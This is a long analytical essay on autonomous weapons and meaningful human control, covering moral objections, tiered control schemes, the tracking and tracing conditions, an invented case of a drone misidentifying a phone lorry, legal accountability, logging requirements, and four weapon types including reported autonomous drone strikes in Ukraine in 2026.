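A gunner who shells a trench doesn't decide to kill any particular soldier in it, and a bomber crew doesn't know who is in the barracks it bombs. If morality requires a person to consider each individual death, it rules out most of what armies have lawfully done for a century as well as autonomous weapons.

In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit and humanitarian worker, argues that timing sets autonomous weapons apart. Someone may authorise the weapon, he writes, but at the moment of death nobody holds that death in conscience and chooses it. The same is true of a cruise missile, though, since the officer who launched it at a barracks may be asleep when it lands. If the killing is still the officer's own act, that is because the officer chose that barracks, and the timing matters little.

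Some critics accept that their objection also applies to older weapons, and condemn those too. LiCAS News reports that Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, who represented the Holy See at the UN in New York, applied the objection to landmines and to every weapon used without proper human control. This position is consistent, and the objection fits mines well, but few would extend it to all artillery.

Asaro's wording allows a more moderate reading, in which a decision "in each and every use of force" need not be a decision about each individual. The battery commander who decides to bombard a particular trench satisfies the principle if he or she is well enough informed. Telling a drone to attack anyone with a rifle in a valley does not satisfy it, because each strike is a separate use of force that nobody has considered. On this reading, the moral principle, like the law, depends on what counts as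 a single use of force.

Asaro also requires the person who decides to have enough time, training and information. He warns that someone rapidly confirming a list of targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton. A planner who studied one bunker for a week could meet his conditions more fully than an operator with three seconds to decide on each incoming missile.

#### Machines that choose among people

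Critics have a better reply. A shell kills whoever is near the place a person picked, whereas an autonomous weapon that targets people selects which of them to strike based on what its sensors register. Heyns (2017) argues that people remain in the wider loop, but a computer determines whom to release force against, and when.

Sorting is not obviously worse for the victims. A weapon that spared everyone without a rifle could kill fewer people than a barrage that spared no one, and a farmer in the valley might well prefer it. The critics object that the dead man was singled out without any person choosing him or judging whether he was reaching for a weapon or throwing it away.

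Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. But he traces the unease about such weapons to respect for the enemy as a person, which he thinks requires some relation between the people on each side. Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) reviews the meanings of "dignity" and concludes that autonomous weapons offend against it in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advises opponents not to rest their case on dignity alone.

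The dignity argument seems strong against weapons that pick out people but weak against a drone that picks out radars, since a radar has no dignity. The crew inside the radar vehicle may die, but they would also die if a person had chosen the vehicle. The Holy See asks for much more than the argument supports, because it wants the ban to also cover autonomous weapons whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life. International humanitarian law permits such loss from older weapons, such as shells, if it is not excessive, so the ban would hold the drone to a stricter standard.

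### Proposals for control that varies

Several scholars have looked for a middle ground between requiring a stop switch on every weapon and letting each government decide for itself. Roff and Moyes proposed three layers of control. Before a conflict, control comes from design, testing, training and doctrine. During an attack, commanders need accurate information about the technology and the place, and must be able to act in time. Afterwards, someone has to be accountable. Roff and Moyes asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, but not as a substitute for judgment about a particular attack. A government could cite their paper to support lifecycle control, but not to justify omitting control during an attack.

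The Italian scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, set out a more detailed scheme in a 2021 article in *Ethics & International Affairs*. They gave human control three jobs: to catch malfunctions, to make sure that someone can be held responsible, and to keep decisions about life with moral agents. They then adapted a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

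1. A person considers the target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses from it.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software selects and attacks with no human involvement.

Under the proposal, how much control a weapon needs would depend on what it attacks, where it operates and how it works. By default, the two strictest levels of control would apply to every weapon, unless states had agreed internationally on an exception. An obvious candidate for an exception is a gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

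The "context-appropriate" control in the UN drafts has no such default. If the text doesn't mention night operations in a suburb, a commander can argue that the matter is open. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, the same omission would mean that a person must choose the target. Canada's position could accommodate their scheme, since neither requires real-time control of every system.

The scheme would be hard to adopt because states would have to agree on the exceptions, and the GGE took three years to agree on much less. Its scale also fails to separate who picks the target from who can stop the weapon. A missile with no communications link, fired at a bunker that a person has studied, fits the label of the first level. But Noel Sharkey's fuller description of that level also requires the person to be aware of the situation at the time of the attack and to have a way to call it off quickly,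 and this missile can't be called off.

### When the comparison with a shell holds

A decision made in advance governs a shell because the gunner knows what the shell is meant to hit, the shell arrives soon, and little changes on the way. Brazil's delegate at the GGE applied this reasoning to existing fire-and-forget weapons, which need no guidance from their users after launch. They fly for a relatively short time, he said, so operators still know the circumstances when the weapon strikes. A munition that can circle for hours or even days is materially different, he argued, even if someone has given it a specific target.

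What counts as a short time depends on the place. If changes that would alter the commander's decision occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). The rates in the table are invented.

| Time since the last look | Market street, one such change every 10 minutes | Empty coast, one every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10% | 0.02% |
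| 15 minutes | 78% | 0.25% |
| 70 minutes | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Based on these numbers, a shell that lands in the market one minute after the last observation is riskier than a missile that reaches the coast 70 minutes after the last observation.

Knowing the specific target doesn't remove the problem of a long delay between the decision and the attack. Norway said that weapons that run for a very long time or operate over a wide area raise concerns about human judgment even when an operator has determined the target. Cuba added that choosing a target during planning does not guarantee meaningful control in a changing environment. Canada was more confident, saying that people are able to determine and verify that a target or group of targets is legitimate, though it wanted special measures where targets are grouped.

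The radar-hunting drone over an empty coast can meet the conditions on time and surroundings but not the one on the target, because nobody knows which radar it will find. Its defenders therefore can't rely on the comparison with a shell. They have to show that every object in the area that fits the description would be a lawful target throughout the search, and that destroying any of them would be proportionate, so that it doesn't matter which one the drone attacks. Planners could sometimes show this for a military radar on a shore without civilians, but not for people with rifles in a valley.

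## Who answers when control is spread over many people

Suppose planners had good reason to think that any radar on an empty shore was a lawful target, but the drone they launched still killed civilians. Someone should answer for those deaths, but the decision to launch relied on work by engineers, testers, lawyers and officials who never heard of the mission. In her Homeland Security Newswire commentary, Areej imagines a weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. She lists the commander and the operator as possibly responsible, along with whoever designed the weapon, trained its model or certified it.

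It is hard to blame any of the people who share control without showing that they knew of the danger and could have done something about it. Lifecycle control tends to separate that knowledge from the power to act on it. An engineer may know which vehicles confuse the software but have no say in where the armed forces fly the weapon, while the commander who decides that may know only what was in a briefing. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, meaning serious harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

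### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions, tracking and tracing, for keeping a machine under control in a way that avoids gaps in responsibility. It adapts both from a theory of when people are responsible for their everyday actions.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system can produce correct results without doing this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Whether a system tracks those reasons therefore depends on what it would have done if the facts had been different. The radar-hunting drone tracks them only if it would have held its fire had the lorry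 not been a radar.

Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must understand, or be "in the position to understand", what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is to blame for having chosen to drink.

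One person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which everyone means well but nobody meets both. The programmers know the weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will deal with those limits, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training.

Neither condition requires anyone to act at the moment force is used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view, which they attribute to Asaro and others, that a person must always take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. They argue that control in the morally relevant sense can work across distance and time. Canada's view that commanders can exercise control before an attack is compatible with their argument.

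But the account requires much more than following procedures. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that he or she does. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once.

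Users and designers share responsibility for these checks. An airline pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should find out before take-off whether it will let him do what he ought to do. He can't inspect everything himself, so the designers owe him a system he can check. If they made that unreasonably difficult, responsibility for an accident may trace back to them.

In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of the time would fail the tracking condition if they could start attacks unsupervised in cluttered surroundings. Recognition software has since improved, so their verdict may no longer hold for every weapon. But it shows that someone can accept control in advance in principle and still reject most actual uses of it.

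### Turning the conditions into requirements

The two conditions give engineers an aim but few instructions. *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes four properties that a design team could work towards:

- The team defines the morally risky situations in which the system may operate.
- The people and the machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other.
- Nobody bears more responsibility than matches their ability and authority to control the system.
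- Each action of the system links explicitly to the action of a person who is aware of being responsible.

The property about authority is the hardest for armed forces to meet. Under this standard, it would be unfair to make a commander answer for software that the supplier lets nobody inspect. The armed forces would have to get access to the software, or give someone who already has access the power to refuse a launch.

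Critics and later authors have found tracking harder to define. The relevant reasons may be those of a commander, a designer or a legislator, and these can conflict. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats tracking as a way of uncovering the human will behind a long chain of system behaviour, and stresses that it is "not value neutral". Deciding which reasons are relevant requires a moral judgement.

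A system can also follow someone's immediate reasons perfectly but not their more distant ones, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out about AI agents. A drone that destroys a radar beside a clinic as ordered may still defeat the commander's wider purpose of sparing civilians.

That paper also takes up the argument that a system must respond to the reasons people ought to have, not just the reasons they actually have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 account doesn't require this. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to win an advantage, they count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants. Their account is better for assigning blame, since it would be odd to describe a deliberate crime as a loss of control, but they accept that it can't show that a weapon is fit to use.

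### A phone lorry mistaken for a radar

In this invented case, an engineer at the supplier writes the drone's target profile two years before the strike. The profile describes a mobile radar as a lorry with a tall mast, and lets the drone attack only if it also detects a radar signal. No civilian lorries in the region have masts at the time. Testers show the recognition software 1,000 pictures of vehicles. It gets 980 right and mistakes an ordinary lorry for a radar in the other 20. The testers note these errors in an annex as harmless, because ordinary lorries emit no radar signal. Government lawyers clear the drone for use against radars that are transmitting.

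Enemy crews then learn to switch off their radars when they hear a drone. Three weeks before the strike, the supplier issues an update that lets the drone attack a silent lorry if the picture matches. A defence official accepts the update without the new trials and legal review that such a change needs, reasoning that the recognition software has not changed. A briefing officer tells the commander that the drone is "98% accurate", and the crew launches it without a link. The drone finds and strikes a lorry with a mast, killing two technicians. The lorry belongs to a phone company that has begun to serve villages that lost their towers in the fighting.

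| Person | What they knew | What they did not know | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who wrote the profile | Only military lorries had masts, and the drone would check for a signal | That phone companies would later use similar lorries | The dated profile, with its assumptions |
| Tester | The software took 20 ordinary lorries for radars | That an update would remove the signal check | The full results, and a list of who received the annex |
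| Lawyer | The drone attacked only transmitting radars | That the update existed | The legal opinion, with the software version it covers |
| Engineer who wrote the update | The drone could now attack silent lorries | That the software had confused ordinary lorries with radars | The change log, and the notice sent with the update |
| Official who accepted it | The signal check had gone | What the check had been preventing | The acceptance form, with the reason for ordering no review |
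| Commander | The area, the hours and the figure of 98% | What the figure measured, and that the software had changed | The briefing, the mission order and the intelligence reports on local traffic |

The drone was dangerous because its software confused ordinary lorries with radars and nothing else now stopped it from attacking them. The tester had relied on the signal check, and the person who wrote the update had relied on the recognition software, so each had a fairly good reason to think the drone was safe.

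The commander could have learned a lot by asking what the 98% was a percentage of, because very different tests can produce that figure. The table's last column assumes that the drone passes ten ordinary vehicles and that its errors are independent.

| Pictures in the test | Radars recognised | Other vehicles recognised | Accuracy | Other vehicles mistaken for radars | Chance of at least one mistake in ten |
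|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 radars, 100 others | 900 | 80 | 98% | 20% | 89% |
| 500 radars, 500 others | 490 | 490 | 98% | 2% | 18% |
| 100 radars, 900 others | 82 | 898 | 98% | 0.2% | 2% |

The testers in this case had used 900 radars and 100 other vehicles. The briefing officer's figure was correct, but the drone would still have attacked one in five ordinary lorries.

The drone failed the tracking condition because it would have struck that lorry regardless of the commander's aim, which was to destroy radars and spare everyone else. Tracing is harder to judge because "in the position to understand" can be read broadly. Both the official and the commander could have asked for the annex. If being able to ask is enough, somebody in almost any organisation will satisfy the condition, and the responsibility gap disappears on paper. It seems better to count only people who had a reason to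 ask, could have had the answer in time, and could have acted on it. The official probably qualifies, because the supplier's notice described the change. The commander qualifies only if someone had mentioned the update or the phone lorries.

### The legal routes

#### The state

A state answers for what its armed forces do. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". In its 2022 report, which Digital Watch quotes, the GGE affirmed that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits involving autonomous weapons.

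Holding the state responsible works best when control is spread over many people, because nobody has to find one guilty person. A tribunal could arguably combine what the government's tester, official and commander each knew. That would be harder if the tester worked for the supplier, whose knowledge does not automatically count as the state's. The tribunal would also have to find a breach, and an honest mistake about a target does not always amount to a breach. The victims' lawyers would have to argue that the state failed to take feasible precautions when it accepted the software update untested. The state could reply that those duties apply to people who plan attacks, not to an office that accepts software.

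Few courts could hear such a case anyway. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States settled in 1996, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

#### The commander

To convict the commander of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove the commander's state of mind. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack on them, and this commander meant to hit a radar. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as enough for a similar crime. Recklessness means knowingly taking the risk, so the case would depend on whether anyone had warned the commander of it. A commander who had heard only the "98%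 accurate" figure would be negligent at most.

Command responsibility looks more promising, because it covers superiors who *should have known*. But it makes them answer only for crimes their subordinates commit. A drone can't commit a crime, and if no person in the unit had a guilty mind, the commander failed to prevent an accident, which the doctrine doesn't cover.

Military law goes further than international criminal law here. Canada's National Defence Act, for example, makes it an offence to perform a military duty negligently. A court martial could convict a Canadian commander for failing to ask about the figure, though the offence would be much less serious than a war crime.

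#### The operator

The operator who launched the drone was under orders, could not see what it was approaching and could not stop it, so there is little to charge him or her with. With a working link, an operator who watched the drone approach a lorry with a phone company's name on its side and did nothing would have to explain why.

Real-time control thus gives investigators someone to question, but that person may not be the right one to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The reprimand an Army board recommended after the Patriot shootdown of an F-18 may be an example, if Hawley is right that the crew never knew they had engaged an aircraft.

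#### The developer

Convicting the engineers of a war crime would be very difficult. They did not write the profile or the update for a particular attack, and a prosecutor would normally have to show that they knew they were helping someone commit a crime or meant to do so. Civil claims face other obstacles. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis combat system, but in 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the claims against both because the law barred suits over combat activities in wartime. The government that bought the weapon has a better chance against the supplier, which it could pursue for breach of contract if the supplier hid the annex and the contract required full test results.

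### Whether existing law is enough

Leah West, a Carleton University professor and former Canadian Forces officer and federal national-security lawyer, thinks the law already assigns responsibility for individual decisions. *For Canada, the march of the killer robots is getting hard to avoid* (Reevely, 2026) reports her view that people who give an AI system the freedom to attack are responsible for what happens even if they don't know how the system works, just as they are if they authorise a strike on information they know is flimsy. She describes having her initials put next to a strike order and says, "You've got to feel confident."

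This is a very good rule for commanders, because it gives whoever signs a strong reason to ask what 98% means, and they can refuse to launch if nobody knows. But her comparison is with an officer who *knows* the information is flimsy. The commander in the invented case thought it was sound, and that kind of ignorance is often an excuse in a war crimes trial. The law may require the commander to account for the decision and the state to pay compensation, but still not be enough to convict anyone of a serious crime.

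Several governments, including the United States and Russia, also consider existing law sufficient. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, records that in March 2026 the United States proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations objected. The wording would matter in the phone lorry case. The commander probably acted in good faith and might well have met the American standard, but it is much harder to claim that the drone was under human control.

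Campaigners take the opposite view. In their 2015 report *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers could all escape liability for a fully autonomous weapon, unless someone deliberately used it to commit a crime. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) claims more generally that responsibility and accountability "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control".

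That statement welcomes measures that help users understand a weapon, which is close to what the tracing condition requires. It does not require that a person be able to act at the moment of force. To argue from accountability to real-time control, campaigners also need to claim that only someone present at that moment can have both the knowledge and the power to act. This is plausible for the phone lorry, because an operator with a clear picture could have had both.

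However, having people at the controls doesn't guarantee that anyone will be punished. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew could see the building but mistook it for another. Investigators found human, technical and procedural failures, and the military disciplined 16 people. None faced criminal charges, since the investigators concluded that nobody had known it was a hospital. This gap exists even without autonomy, which probably widens it by adding more people and removing the last person who might have noticed a mistake. On grounds of accountability alone, the case for naming someone before launch who has the knowledge and power to refuse seems stronger than the case for real-time control.

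Kened Sadiku, a spokesperson for Canada's defence department, told Reevely that human involvement offers the chance to "challenge biased data and hold a decision-maker accountable". The official who accepted the update was also a human decision-maker, but a court could hold that official accountable only with a record of what they had been shown.

### Records and investigations

Under the December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states "must" ensure effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of international humanitarian law, and to act on them. The draft did not specify which records investigators would need. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Ukraine argued that such duties reflect customary law and are not purely an internal matter, while Mozambique wanted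 each state to decide how to carry them out. Peru could accept dropping the word "internal". An investigation by the same unit that planned the strike would satisfy the December wording if it was effective, which is a good reason to drop the word.

The negotiators also used "traceable" in a different sense from the philosophers. The United Kingdom explained that the term is generally about being able to reconstruct a system's lifecycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than finding an accountable decision-maker. A weapon could be fully traceable in this sense even if nobody understood it well enough before launch, and a commander could understand a weapon well but keep no records. Since the group cut the word from the adopted text, a state that wants either kind of traceability has to write it into its own rules.

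Investigators need records as well as wreckage to determine who was responsible for an attack. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Areej reports that the Ukrainians found an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and that air defence commanders concluded the drone had guided itself. The wreckage may show how the drone worked, but not who chose its targets or what its crew believed it would attack.

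A one-way attack drone without a link has a similar problem even for its own side, because it destroys its log along with the target. The launch station therefore has to keep a copy of everything loaded into the drone. Investigators could then run the same software on pictures of a phone lorry and see whether it makes the same mistake. A drone that survives, or can transmit, should record much more. Together the logs should contain:

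- the exact software version, with a check that it matches the approved one
- the active target profile, its threshold, and the limits on area, time and number of strikes
- the sensor data behind each decision to attack, the score of the match, and the objects the drone rejected
- its position and the time, and how it determined its position
- the state of the link, and every command that anyone sent or the drone received

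The paper records should name who made each decision, from the target profile to the launch, and show when they made it, what information they had, and whether they could have refused. One named person should also confirm before launch that this version of the drone suits this mission, after seeing every change since the legal review and a breakdown of the drone's errors by vehicle type. If that person has five minutes and no power to stop the launch, signing makes them someone to blame without giving them any control.

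Investigators should come from outside the chain of people who approved the weapon and the strike, and they need the power to demand the supplier's test results and messages. They should secure the logs before anyone updates the software again. They then have to distinguish what each person did not know from what that person could not have known. They should also be able to ground every drone running the same version during the investigation, since the others will make the same mistake when they encounter a phone lorry.

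## Four kinds of weapon judged by both standards

Investigators with complete records still need a standard to judge them by, and their choice of standard can change the verdict. In the four cases below, a weapon passes the real-time standard only if someone can intervene and has enough time and information to do so. It passes the lifecycle standard only if people have tested it, reviewed it and planned its use so well that they leave the machine no decision that requires human judgment.

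### A ship's gun in automatic mode

A close-in gun such as Phalanx is a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. Engineers decided long ago which speeds and courses make an object a target, and navies have tested the gun and trained crews on it for more than four decades. The captain decides when to switch on the automatic mode and keeps friendly aircraft out of the way. The gun then picks its targets and fires by itself. A sailor can switch the gun off, but a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds.

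Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, told AFP that soldiers oversee such systems without approving each strike. He considered the risks relatively limited on the high seas, against missiles with identifiable signatures, according to Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. Leah West gave Reevely a similar reason why ship defence is uncontroversial, saying that if only military objectives are in range, it may not matter whether a human is in the loop.

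On the open sea, then, the gun is under lifecycle control. It is also under weak real-time control, because the sailor can stop it from firing again but can seldom prevent the first burst.

The gun's accidents suggest that the captain's earlier decisions matter more than the switch. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx on the USS El Paso destroyed a target drone, fired at it again as it fell, and hit the USS Iwo Jima, killing one person. In February 1991, the gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds struck the Missouri. A sailor would have had a second or two to notice that another ship was in the line of fire, but the commanders could have kept the ships further apart beforehand. Human error can also cause accidents. In 1996, the Japanese destroyer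 Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target, and investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire too early. Both airmen survived.

If the ship sails near an airport, the real-time verdict stays the same because the sailor still has the same switch. But the captain can no longer assume that anything approaching fast is a missile. The lifecycle verdict therefore changes, because leaving the gun in automatic mode there means leaving it to make a decision that needs human judgment.

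Canada's defence AI strategy requires a human in the loop for lethal force. Canada's frigates carry Phalanx, whose automatic mode breaks this rule if the human has to approve every engagement. Canada could reply that shooting at a missile is not lethal force, or that software from the 1970s is not AI, but either answer would mean that the rule doesn't cover one of the few autonomous weapons Canada already has.

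### A munition that seeks radar signals

Israel's Harpy, a munition from the 1990s, flies over an area for hours and dives on a radar when it detects its signal. Engineers decide which signals count, testers measure how well the munition recognises them, and lawyers decide where forces may use it. Planners then choose the area and the time. The munition itself selects which radar to attack and when, and without a communications link nobody can intervene. Paragraph 25 covers the Harpy because the planners have chosen only a category of target.

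The target profile is about as narrow as possible, since few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. But it describes only the radar, not its surroundings. Gisel told AFP that hitting a radar on infrastructure that civilians also use would be at odds with IHL. That seems too broad, because a radar can be important enough to justify some harm to civilians. But a person still has to weigh that harm against the radar's importance, because the munition can't.

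Better software doesn't help with this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy has twenty radars, three of them on or beside buildings with people inside. The munition never mistakes anything else for a radar and is equally likely to find any of the twenty. Each munition then has a 15% chance of striking one of the three, so a unit that launches ten should expect 1.5 such strikes. An operator with a link who recognised four out of five of these sites would reduce that to 0.3. Planners could do as well without a link if they located the three radars beforehand and kept the munitions away from them, provided the enemy didn't move the others.

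A radar seeker can also go badly astray. In April 1999, during the air campaign against Yugoslavia, a NATO missile that homes in on radar signals hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, in neighbouring Bulgaria, injuring nobody. That missile flew for minutes at most, and a munition that searches for hours has far more time to leave the area its planners intended.

Over an empty coast, a munition without a link to an operator fails the real-time standard, as it would anywhere else. It passes the lifecycle standard if planners have looked at the coast recently, every radar on it is military, and the munition disarms itself at the edge of the area. The lifecycle verdict seems better because an operator watching the screen would have nothing to decide, but it depends on the search being short. If something that would change the planners' decision happens about once every 100 hours, the chance of it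 happening is 2% during a two-hour search and nearly 9% during a nine-hour search.

Near a town, the munition without a link fails both standards.

A weapon can also be under real-time control without being under lifecycle control. The Harop, a later Israeli munition, has a camera and a link to its operator, who can call off an attack. A force could buy a similar munition, skip the trials and the legal review, and send it over a town with an alert operator at the controls. Civilians might be safer than they would be under a well-tested munition that nobody can call off after launch, at least until the operator tires or someone jams the link.

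### A drone that finishes its operator's attack

Small attack drones often lose their link to the operator near the end of the flight, when they are low and close to enemy jammers. Some therefore carry target-tracking software. The operator finds a tank on the video, decides to attack it and locks the software onto it, and the drone can then steer itself if the video cuts out. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, armed forces in the war in Ukraine had used machine vision at scale only in this way by the summer of 2026.

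Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told New Scientist that his unit's drones can lock onto a target, track it and steer themselves over the last metres, but do not choose targets without an operator, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. The Ukrainian accounts describe rules that allow this, under which a person has to identify and confirm the target but software may do the steering. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a broader ban on AI in the final stage of an interception, which would seem to rule out such drones.

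The UN characterisation probably does not cover this drone, because its operator has determined the specific target. The long dispute over adding "identify" to "select and engage" makes no difference here, since the drone doesn't select anything. Exclusion would also exempt the drone from the text's limits on duration and its measures on deactivation, because the characterisation in paragraph 25 is, as the ICRC told the GGE, the foundation for all the provisions that follow.

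The drone could still fall within the definition of an autonomous weapon, depending on what it does when it loses sight of the tank. If it flies on to the last known position or disarms, a person's choice still governs the attack. If it looks for another tank, the software is selecting a target. Because the chair said that "is capable of" applies to the whole paragraph, a drone with that function may count as an autonomous weapon even if its crew never uses it. An inspector couldn't tell from the outside whether a drone has the function, and a software update could quickly add or remove it.

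The drone meets the real-time standard until its link fails, because the operator saw the target and approved the attack while the drone was flying. Nobody can stop the drone once the link fails, but a rule that rejected it for this reason would also reject most guided missiles.

Under the lifecycle standard, whether the drone passes depends on how far it is from the target when it loses its link. At 50 metres per second, a drone that loses its link 500 metres away hits the target ten seconds later. In a market street where an important change occurs every ten minutes on average, the chance of one occurring during those ten seconds is 1.7%. If the link fails 5 km away, the flight takes 100 seconds and the chance rises to 15%. The drone therefore passes if its designers make the operator's approval expire quickly and its testers have measured how often its lock shifts to something nearby.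 Jamming tends to degrade the image before it cuts the link, so the testers should also measure how well operators choose targets from a poor image.

### A drone that finds its own target

A drone that searches for targets on its own, with no communications link, resembles the radar seeker, but it uses a camera and may attack far more kinds of target, including people. Two reports from the summer of 2026 describe such drones in use.

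#### The account of a Ukrainian test

New Scientist published the first report on 10 June. Its headline, as given in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), presents the killings as fact, but the claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He said at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched to what he called "Terminator mode".

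*Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes a source as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." The drones were meant to attack everything they recognised in the area. Crews later sent piloted drones to look and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The Ukrainian news site Glavcom points out that no video of the attack exists. The deaths are inferred from what the piloted drones showed afterwards, and because that part of the front was under constant fire, something else could have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he makes drones for a living. Kyiv had not confirmed the test by mid-August, according to Small Wars Journal.

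A more senior source, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as far back as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. He may have meant the same test rather than a separate event. His statement makes it more likely that the test took place, but evidence about who or what killed the soldiers is still missing.

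If the account is accurate, nobody had real-time control. People chose the area and the number of drones and left nearly everything else to the software. The law forbids making someone who is out of the fight the object of an attack, and a drone that attacks every person it recognises would do that to a wounded man in a trench. This problem would remain even if, as a defender might argue, no civilians were left there and artillery would have killed the same soldiers, because a gunner who shells a trench doesn't aim at the wounded man in it. The planners could not know who would be wounded or surrendering ten minutes later, so the test fails the lifecycle standard as well. Attacking anything in an area also risks hitting one's own side, as the Ukrainian agency UNIAN reports.

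According to Glavcom, the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage kept the technology from wider use, though officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it. The ban would also have ruled out this test unless somebody had made an exception, so an exception would be the first thing to look for in the records.

#### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* identifies them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had guided itself.

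Several groups contributed to that conclusion, and they established different things.

| Who | What they reported or concluded |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian air-defence officials | The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals |
| Forensic investigators and drone experts | The drones had cameras and small computers but no antennas, and the unencrypted software held pictures of the terrain and a list of objects to attack |
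| Serhiy Minaiev, the city's air-defence commander | "Machines are making decisions to strike" |
| Nvidia | The computers in the reporters' photographs were its Jetson Orin modules, a consumer product |
| Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington | This was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians |

The findings about the wreckage come from one side in the war. The New York Times reporters saw two other Russian drones, largely intact, but as Meduza notes, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed what the computers were, but not what they did.

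No operator can stop a drone that has no antenna, but a cruise missile can lack an antenna too. Only the list of objects in the software suggests that the software chose what to hit.

How much the drone chose is uncertain. According to the investigators, operators had sent it to a particular filling station, and its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the point to strike. Paragraph 25 covers the drone if the target was whichever tank it found, but might not if the target was the filling station, because people had determined that. The chair's explanation in the United Nations transcript supports covering a system that makes its own choice from a class of objects, but nobody asked him about a class of objects inside one small site.

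The drone never reached the propane tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths was a navigation failure; the software had not mistaken anybody for a target. A pilot with a working link might have steered round the building. But a pilot who carried out the order and hit the tanks, which were beside apartments, could have killed many more people.

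The drone fails the real-time standard because nobody could stop it, and the lifecycle standard because planners sent an experimental weapon into a city. The second failure is more serious. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the filling station was a military objective, and if it wasn't, the attack would have been unlawful however much control people had over the drone.

#### What the UN and the ICRC had confirmed

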